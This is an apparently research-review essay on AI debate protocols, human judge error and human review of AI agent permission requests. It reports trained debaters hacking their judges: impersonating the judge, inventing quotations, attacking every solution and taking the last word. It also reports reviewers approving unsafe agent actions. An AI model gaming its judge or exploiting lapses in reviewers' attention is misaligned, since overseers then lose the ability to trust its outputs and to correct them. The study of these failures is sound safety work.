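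Mainstream judges did badly in consultancy largely because a single consultant could talk them out of correct answers. When a judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges stayed right 39.5% of the time and sceptics 60.9%. Having an opponent argue the other side provides some protection. Mainstream judges moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

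Belief group was a poor way to find the weakest judges. The sceptics were only about two points behind the mainstream judges at both the start and the end of the debate sessions. Initial confidence was more informative. Among judges who started with a wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence but only 33.3% of those with high confidence, even though an opponent was present to explain the error. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the high-confidence group, although the difference from debate may be due to chance.

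Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may also come from practice and from better judges. All the judges did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The seven-point gain from before to after a debate doesn't depend on comparing the two groups of judges, but it applies only to the selected judges.

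### When research makes a wrong answer look better

Judges may also know, or think they know, which answer the AI system favours. If the system is usually right, they have good reason to trust that answer, but trusting it makes the system's occasional errors harder to catch. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of this problem on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. In both, the AI system's own answers were right 75% of the time, and the researchers told participants that the system was usually but not always right.

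In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, consulting a chatbot before giving a final answer. Half of them first read the AI system's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the AI system's answer.

Each participant had one question on which the AI system's original answer was wrong. Only 72 of the 192 participants got that question right, a miss rate of 62.5%. Even that result may overstate the judges' skill, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot happened to support the right answer when the participant asked. In 40 others, participants caught the chatbot contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Those methods would be less useful against a more capable system that gave consistent wrong answers.

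Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly improve overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% without them). It did improve accuracy on the questions the AI system got wrong, where oversight matters most. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so the result needs replication. Still, like the COVID-19 results, it suggests that an opposing argument helps protect people from a persuasive wrong answer.

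The second study tested consultancy, not debate. It gave 106 freelancers much more time and money. Each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, and most earned at least $840. They saw the AI system's answer and reasoning before starting their research, and half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Overall, the list made no difference to accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without.

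Participants became more confident in the AI system's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. An argument for a wrong conclusion usually contains many true statements, and checking those first makes the whole argument look sound. More time for research could therefore make a judge more confident in a wrong answer. Hiding which answer the AI system favours until the judge has heard both sides might help, though judges may be able to guess.

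### Better individual judges, more shared mistakes

The second study is unusually informative about individuals because each person answered 48 questions. If the questions were all equally hard, luck alone would give equally good judges' scores a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The actual standard deviation was 4 points for people who saw only the AI system's answer and 6 for those who also got the research questions. The smaller spread suggests that people tended to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong.

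Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points, about twice what chance alone would produce. The best two, at 89.6% and 87.5%, beat all 106 people in the main study, while the worst two scored 50.0% and 58.3%. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and ten is a small sample. If the pattern is real, the AI system's answers made the weakest judges more accurate and the strongest less accurate.

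Whether that is an improvement depends on which worst case a developer wants to limit. If an important question might happen to go to the worst judge, bringing that judge closer to 75% helps. But it also makes a second opinion less useful, because judges who adopt the AI system's errors make the same mistakes.

A statistical model of the second study leads to the same conclusion. It estimates how much confidence in the right answer varied between judges and between questions. On a typical question, the average judge ended up about 77% confident in the right answer. A judge two standard deviations weaker would be about 66% confident, while the average judge would be only about 38% confident on a question two standard deviations harder. With these judges and questions, avoiding the hardest questions would improve the worst case more than replacing the weakest judge.

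### An earlier success that may not last

These results are less encouraging than a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the chatbot fewer messages, 4.5 on average compared with 5.6 for people who ended up wrong. In a second dataset, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8.

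The researchers' suggested explanation is that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. This strategy does better than either the person or the chatbot alone, as long as people know some things the chatbot does not. It involves little checking of the chatbot's answers, so the advantage would disappear as chatbots came to know nearly everything their users know.

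The message counts fit this explanation but don't prove it. Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers, whatever strategy people use. The pattern also didn't appear on the reading questions, where people working with the chatbot had done better too. A direct test would record what people believed before they saw the chatbot's answer, then count how often they rejected its wrong answers on subjects they knew nothing about.

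Recchia, Mangat and colleagues caution in the 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias* that their negative results apply only to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about whether better ones would work. Neither study included a debate in which two sides answered each other over several rounds.

### The judges missing from the data

All of these experiments left out some of the people most likely to judge badly. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with others and how well they explained their verdicts. Those 21 were right 88% of the time when judging debates. If the other nine had been right only 60% of the time, the same as people with no help, the average would have been about 80%. Nobody knows how the nine would have done, and some may have been good judges who disagreed with the majority.

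Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 participants, two because they could not correctly identify what had happened in the story and 29 because they had read faster than 400 words per minute. The researchers had already turned away people who twice failed a question about the task. If the 31 had guessed at random, including them would barely have changed the average accuracy, which was close to 50%. But such participants matter much more for a worst-case guarantee. If they were equally common in a developer's workforce, about 8% of its judges might give arbitrary verdicts.

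As with the preference datasets, such exclusions are sensible but leave it unclear how an unfiltered workforce would perform. Researchers could show this by also publishing results that include the excluded participants.

Most of the experiments also collected too few verdicts per person to identify bad judges. The last column of the table below gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a single judge who is right 70% of the time.

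| Study | Who was left out | Verdicts per judge | Margin for one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Fast readers and people who failed checks | 1 | No useful estimate |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | People who rushed or failed comprehension questions | 4 | ±45 points |
| Rahman and colleagues, debates | 17 of the 68 consultancy judges | About 9 | ±30 points |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Freelancers who seemed unreliable in a trial task | 48 | ±13 points |

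If 51 equally good judges each gave nine verdicts, about 5 would score below half by luck alone, and a developer who dismissed them would lose judges as good as the rest. Narrowing the margin of error on a judge's score to ±10 percentage points takes about 80 debates per judge, or nearly 15 hours at the 11 minutes that Rahman and colleagues' debates took. That is a lot of time for an experiment but not for someone who judges debates for a living. Each debate also needs many judges, to distinguish a hard debate from a bad judge. Liu and colleagues planned for only five people per rewritten debate, so their data cannot show which of the 64 was the most misleading.

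A developer could apply the researchers' exclusion rules in everyday work, discarding verdicts from anyone who reads too fast or cannot say what the debate was about. The published results would then be a better guide to how the developer's own judges perform, but only if the rules applied to every debate, not just during a trial period.

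## Debate protocols that tolerate wrong answers from the judge

The judges in the previous section had to weigh two complete arguments. Theorists have mostly studied recursive debate, in which the debaters narrow their disagreement until the judge has to settle only one small point. That makes the judge's job easier, but the verdict may depend on a few human answers, and debaters will look for questions that people get wrong.

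### A tree of claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to a program. One debater, Alice, defends the change and another, Bob, looks for flaws. Bob claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice goes through the function step by step to show that it doesn't. Bob disputes one step, which relies on a software library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can now settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without reading the rest of the code.

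All the claims that could come up in a debate form a tree. The root is the claim that the change is correct. Each claim branches into the claims that support it, and the leaves are questions simple enough to ask a person. A single debate follows one path from the root to a leaf. The theory represents the person as a function, H, which takes a question and returns an answer. H is partly random because people don't always answer the same question the same way.

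Repeating a leaf question and taking the majority answer removes random error but not systematic error. If a question is so misleading that people get it right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 answers is right only 2% of the time. The only remedy is to reach the conclusion through other questions.

### Letting the critic overrule some answers

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Hilton and Irving describe a protocol that forces debaters to do this. They assume that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, weighted by a distribution μ, but nobody has to know which ones.

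The protocol adds one rule to an ordinary recursive debate. Bob picks a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he may replace H's answer with any answer he likes.

The rule works because Bob can use it to correct H's mistakes. Suppose Alice's claim is false, but H's mistakes would let her win. Bob can pick exactly the questions H gets wrong and supply the right answers. The debate then runs as if H never erred, so Bob wins if the original protocol works with an error-free judge.

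A dishonest Bob can use the same power against a true claim. Suppose μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's argument needs five particular answers, Bob can defeat it by changing one. But he can't block all her arguments if she has 11 that are each sufficient and share no questions. She may need 21 to be certain of winning, because H's mistakes could block ten more. Hilton and Irving conclude that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors.

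The guarantee therefore protects against accepting false claims but not against rejecting true ones. This limitation matters more in some subjects than in others. A historian can often support a date with several independent kinds of evidence, but a long mathematical proof may fail if a single step does.

One reader of the post gave an extreme example of this drawback. In it, H can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob can overrule H's answer to every relevant one. Alice then wins only if she can prove her answer without H's help.

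Real debaters also have limited computing power. Bob can pick only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, so he may be unable to correct mistakes that follow no simple pattern. Hilton and Irving think, though "not with confidence", that some meaningful guarantee would still hold under this restriction.

### Debaters choose the questions

The fraction ε means little until someone specifies μ. μ could describe the questions people normally receive or the questions that trained debaters put to them. Hilton and Irving warn that these may be very different, because debaters could steer towards strange, rare questions that people mostly get wrong.

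The choice also affects how many answers Bob can overrule. If his quota is a fraction of the questions that debaters actually ask, and H gets most of those wrong, Bob cannot correct enough of them. If it is a fraction of ordinary questions, Bob can correct them all, but he may also be able to overrule every answer that a true claim depends on.

A simple calculation shows how much protection is left without the overruling rule. Let κ be the largest factor by which debate makes any question likelier than it is under μ. The questions that H gets wrong have a total probability of at most ε under μ, so they have a probability of at most κε at any point where the debate consults H. If a verdict rests on q answers, the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

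probability of a wrong verdict ≤ qκε

This is a union bound. It holds even if the errors are correlated, but it assumes that the verdict is right whenever all q answers are. With five answers and an ε of 1%, the bound is 5% when κ is 1 and 50% when κ is 10. When κ is 20, the bound reaches 100% and provides no guarantee.

A κ of 20 is not extreme. If μ covers a million equally likely questions and trained debaters use only 10,000 of them, κ is at least 100. Training is also likely to raise κ most for the questions that matter, because debaters who win by exploiting a human error will exploit it again.

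One remedy is to measure H's error rate on the questions the debaters actually ask. Hilton and Irving point out that developers can always find these questions by running the trained debaters. κ is 1 if those questions define μ. But the debaters' habits change as training continues, so the developer would have to keep measuring. Another option is to disallow questions that are very rare under μ, which keeps κ low but also rules out some sound arguments about unusual subjects.

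### A snapshot of the critic

The overruling rule has a practical problem too. Bob must commit in advance to a set of questions, and the list could be far too long to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest storing his choice in a copy of Bob himself:

1. The debaters receive the question they will debate.
2. The developer saves a copy of Bob at that moment and calls it Cliff.
3. Cliff can say, for any question to H, whether Bob may overrule the answer. The developer restores Cliff to the saved state after each query, so that no reply can depend on earlier ones.
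4. The developer draws random questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't claim more than a fraction ε of them.
5. Alice and Bob hold the debate, and Bob may replace H's answer whenever Cliff has claimed the question.

The check in the fourth step doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. If ε is 1%, a sample of 1,000 questions should contain about ten that Cliff claims, and a sample with 30 would show that Bob had exceeded his quota.

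The drawback is that Cliff has to anticipate the whole debate. Bob may realise only near the end which human mistake Alice is relying on, when it is too late to claim that question. Hilton and Irving considered building up Cliff's choices as the debate moves down the tree, but they did not see how to divide the quota, because different branches can lead to the same question.

### Can anyone measure ε?

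A harder objection is that developers want H's judgement mainly on questions with no known answers. They have nothing to compare H's answers with, so it is unclear how an experiment could show that H is wrong on at most 1% of these questions.

One reply to the post was that more effort often produces better answers. A developer who knows μ could sample questions from it, give each one to a team of experts with plenty of time, and count how often H disagrees with them. This would find mistakes caused by haste or lack of knowledge but miss those the experts share, so it gives only a lower bound on the error rate.

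The sample sizes are manageable only when κ is small. If the experts correctly check 300 random answers and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that ε is below 1%. With a κ of 20 and five answers per verdict, keeping the bound at 5% requires an ε of 0.05%. Confirming that with the same confidence takes about 6,000 answers without an error.

The other reply was that the developer could choose ε by raising Bob's quota until debate stops making progress on useful tasks, then lowering it slightly. This gives Bob as much power to correct mistakes as the work allows, but it doesn't show that H's mistakes fit within the quota. The person who suggested this method admitted that it "isn't amazing".

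### One disputed step in a million

A smaller q lowers the bound, and theory suggests that q can be very small. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. (A bit is a single 0 or 1.)

Their main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes down every step of a computation, which they model as a network of simple logical operations. Bob either accepts her work or points to one operation whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which operation Bob chose, then checks the output and two inputs Alice gave for it. For a network of s operations, the judge reads about log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million operations and 33 for a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the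 judge needs to read only on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input.

The proof assumes a judge who reads each bit correctly and never misapplies a rule. If a person misread each bit 0.1% of the time, the union bound would limit wrong verdicts to 2.3% for a million operations, and rereading would lower that further. A step that people misjudge every time is more dangerous. Alice can put her mistake there, and when Bob correctly points to it, the judge sees nothing wrong. If μ gives a million steps equal weight, this step makes ε only one in a million. But Alice can make that step a million times likelier to come up, so κε is 1 and the guarantee disappears.

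Cross-examination saves a great deal of human time. A developer could use some of that time to have, for example, several specialists examine the disputed step for a day, but this helps only if the specialists don't share the judge's blind spot.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Recursive debate can also fail when H makes no mistakes. Alice may split an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of them false, without knowing which. Bob may be sure her conclusion is wrong, but he has to identify a false subclaim to win, and he can't find one either. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose spontaneously in earlier experiments, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025).

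Prover-estimator debate is an alternative in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she can't identify a wrong probability, she can't win by hiding the flaw. The proof shows that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

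The drawback is that Bob can defeat some correct arguments by doubting every part slightly. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps and Bob gives each a probability of 99%, the conclusion's probability is only about 37%. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An argument about a program is stable if many overlapping tests support it. When no stable argument exists, a true claim may lose, but Bob can still defeat false ones.

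Stability makes an argument less sensitive to small doubts about each step, but it does not correct human errors. The theorem treats H's answers as ground truth, so a "correct" verdict is one that follows from them. If people share a misconception about some leaf question, the protocol will build on it. Hilton and Irving's rule addresses that problem but works cleanly only for debaters with unlimited computing power. They hoped to find out whether the two approaches could be combined.

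Prover-estimator debate is still unsettled in other ways. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version fixes by defining stability differently. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first end-to-end test with trained language models and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### What the debate safety case needs from people

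A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) combines debate, guarantees that training explores enough behaviours, a solution to the obfuscated arguments problem, and good human input. Together, these are meant to ensure that training rewards the right behaviour. Continued training during use should then keep the system close enough to that behaviour in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous.

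The restriction to low stakes suits a guarantee like the union bound, which limits how often verdicts are wrong but not how much harm each wrong verdict does. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, later training may correct the damage to a research assistant, but it can't reverse an action that has already destroyed something.

The weakest overseer threatens the case's requirement for "good human input," and Hilton and Irving call systematic human error a weak point of the case. Their protocol would weaken the requirement to allow people to be wrong on up to an ε-fraction of questions.

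Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) question whether that is enough in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes their argument that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that the crucial test is the worst case among "adversarially reachable claims", the claims to which a debater could steer the argument. On this view, a very rare human error still matters if a debater can reliably reach it. In that situation, κ has no useful limit. Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest diverse juries as a partial remedy.

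### Training against a fixed AI judge

In published experiments, nobody has yet trained debaters under Hilton and Irving's rule. Researchers have instead trained AI systems in short debates with an AI judge that reads the whole exchange. These experiments show what debaters learn when their judge has systematic weaknesses, but they do not measure human error.

In the most extensive study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters. The judge here was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team kept frozen so that it could not learn from its mistakes. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

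In the comparison condition, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate condition, Bob criticised the solution before the judge decided. The same model played Alice and Bob. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She declared problems flawed, adopted an authoritative tone and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

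With Bob, the judge largely kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between no debate and direct rewards ((74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45). The gain of two percentage points is small, and the figure for direct rewards comes from a single training run. Accuracy also held steady after its peak, which matters more than the size of the gain. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that requires stopping at the peak is of little use.

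Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster exploitation than asking about one solution. When Alice was required to set out numbered steps, her accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

Kenton and colleagues also found that debaters' skill at exploiting the judge carried over to new problems more easily than their mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses stay much the same from one question to the next, while the mathematics changes. If so, debaters who discover a weakness on a few questions could soon exploit it on many others.

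### A weaker judge and a louder critic

To test a worse judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. The judge became less reliable under every protocol, but more rounds of debate reduced the loss. The loss was largest without Bob, smaller with his critique, and smallest when Alice could also reply to him. With the reply, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been under the stronger judge with only a critique. The reply made no difference with the stronger judge.

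The transcripts are less reassuring than the accuracy figures. Facing the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. When Alice could reply, she wrote in capital letters and made accusations of her own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates.

The researchers also had to limit the length of Bob's critiques in the main experiment. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. In a post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed in those runs. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. But even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, so Bob may be unable to expose some of Alice's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to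 exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Instructions did not keep Bob honest. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded only when the judge rejected them, and by late in training he rarely confirmed any. The same pressure helped when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, because she learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

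Brown-Cohen and Kenton would accept some dishonesty from Bob, because developers would discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts. They also expect AI judges to supply most verdicts, while people design the rules and audit the results. The weakest human overseer would then be an auditor instead of a judge, and would have to notice when an AI judge had been fooled.

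Rewarding Bob for honesty may not solve the problem quickly. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side it favoured. He improved only slowly, although a separate test showed that he could learn to recognise wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from or too hard to change.

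### When the critic wins by attacking everything

In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw the critic exploit the judge more openly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to school competition problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic. In the four-turn version, though, the judge's verdicts worsened sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

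The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn version, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then denounce the solution in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and gave it the last word. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these changes would work or just move the problem elsewhere.

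The proposer could keep improving because correct solutions become more common as long as J (1 minus the sum of the false alarm and miss rates) is positive. A judge that rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones still has a J of 0.15. A reviewer with the same false alarm rate would be nearly useless for deciding which of an agent's actions to allow.

DeepMind may have seen less exploitation because it limited the length of critiques and used harder problems. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, so it had less to gain from learning mathematics. Wells and colleagues call their results an illustration, based on one random seed and one set of problems.

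### A critic the judge can use

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests, without training any models, whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. It scores the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and wrong ones.

Debate improved the score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five debater-judge pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. One of the gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings that improved, the judge's miss rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its false alarm rate stayed about the same.

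Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In all five pairings the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that was not enough. The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they gave after a debate. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge, a 20-billion-parameter model, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, as it began to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it.

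Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so they can't tell which condition matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. A developer could still test both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

Unlike DeepMind, they found that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement and that later rebuttals changed few verdicts. But they tested no judge like DeepMind's weakened one, and they studied single verdicts instead of training.

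Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) imitated training by generating many solutions, critiques and rebuttals, then favouring those that scored best with a weak judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, but adding a critic reversed this. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

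In Arcadia's test, selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable gain over an ordinary critic, but the test covered only 28 questions and applied much weaker pressure than full training. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, debates with a critic that did not learn went no better than having no critic. A fixed critic may be enough until the proposer learns to exploit the critic as well as the judge.

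## Why people stop checking what AI agents ask to do

A reviewer who approves an AI agent's actions usually sees only a short request and a button, often in the middle of other work. Unlike a debate judge, the reviewer usually has no critic with something to gain by pointing out mistakes. In three controlled studies from 2026, people using ordinary approval prompts allowed between 40% and 86% of requests that were dangerous or that violated or exceeded the user's instructions.

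### From request to click

*Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval for coding agents, gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to delete old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make", which runs two sets of instructions in the project. The developer can approve the command, refuse it or, in some tools, tell the software to stop asking about such commands.

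The prompt doesn't show what the project's instructions do. The same command could delete only temporary files in one project but read a password, erase data or contact an outside server in another. To check properly, the developer would have to open the instructions, follow any scripts they call, work out which files and servers they affect, and compare those effects with the original request. *Shall We Approve?* proposes leaving this check to software that would save the state of the agent's isolated workspace, run the command there, and restore the saved state if the effects went beyond the request.

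Sometimes the problem with a request comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user has said that an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so a reviewer would have to find out what went into the file to know to refuse.

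The researchers tested how much extra information helps. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
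| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two miss rates could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they had nothing else to do and half the requests were unsafe. Reviewers in ordinary work have more distractions and far fewer unsafe requests to keep them alert.

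They also have less time. Anthropic estimates that developers get prompts for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 39 seconds each, 100 decisions would take 65 minutes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people without software backgrounds spent about 8 seconds per prompt. At that pace, 100 decisions would take about 13 minutes.

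In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were nearly as likely to approve actions this way as the rest (61% against 67%, a difference that could be chance). Those who knew of security incidents or risky practices involving agents were more likely to do so (70% against 43%), even after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents. The figures are self-reported and the sample was not representative, but they suggest that a company could not find its weakest reviewers by asking who reads code carefully or who follows security news.

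### Attention over a long watch

Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. People spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step per second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer moved two steps at once, which happened twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals. They missed about 15% of these double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

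See, Howe and colleagues confirmed in a 1995 meta-analysis that performance declines on many tasks of this kind, by an amount that depends on the task. The drop that Anthropic's study found over long coding sessions fits this pattern. But Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, while a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Habit or hurry may explain the drop in coding sessions just as well as tired attention does.

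### Rare targets

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Many researchers have since replicated this result. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but they were no worse at telling targets from other items. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

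People might demand more evidence before objecting because doing so can reduce their total mistakes. Suppose a reviewer starts with a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 7% each, then raises this threshold until the miss rate reaches 30%. If the evidence for good and bad items follows two bell curves of equal width, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.8%. Among 10,000 items, 100 of them bad, misses rise from 7 to 30, but total mistakes fall from 700 to about 105. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible will make this shift, but it is a poor choice when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

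The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find the effect, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

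The overall share of dangerous commands may understate how easily people miss them, because each particular kind is rarer still. A developer may see several dangerous commands a year but only one that exposes a password. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

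Nearly all of this research uses pictures, so applying it to written commands is an extrapolation. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether it was right, which makes the extrapolation more plausible. A developer who approves a command and sees nothing go wrong gets similar feedback, and will get it hundreds of times before approving anything harmful.

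Wandering attention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) links misses in a 60-person experiment to moments when people's thoughts had drifted from the task. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced misses by planting extra targets, which is the principle behind seeded tests.

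### Deference to automated advice

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and it was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

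Later studies have found the same tendency among professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced deferred less, but their accuracy still fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong. Similarly, AI-assisted committees in Shi, Christ and colleagues' data did worse than unaided ones on questions the AI model got wrong.

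A permission prompt encourages reviewers to defer to the agent because every request implies that the agent recommends the action. The agent has usually been right before, and the reviewer often knows less than the agent about why the action seems necessary.

### What approval rates show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first post on the automatic checker, and 97% according to its August 2026 post. Anthropic takes such high rates as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

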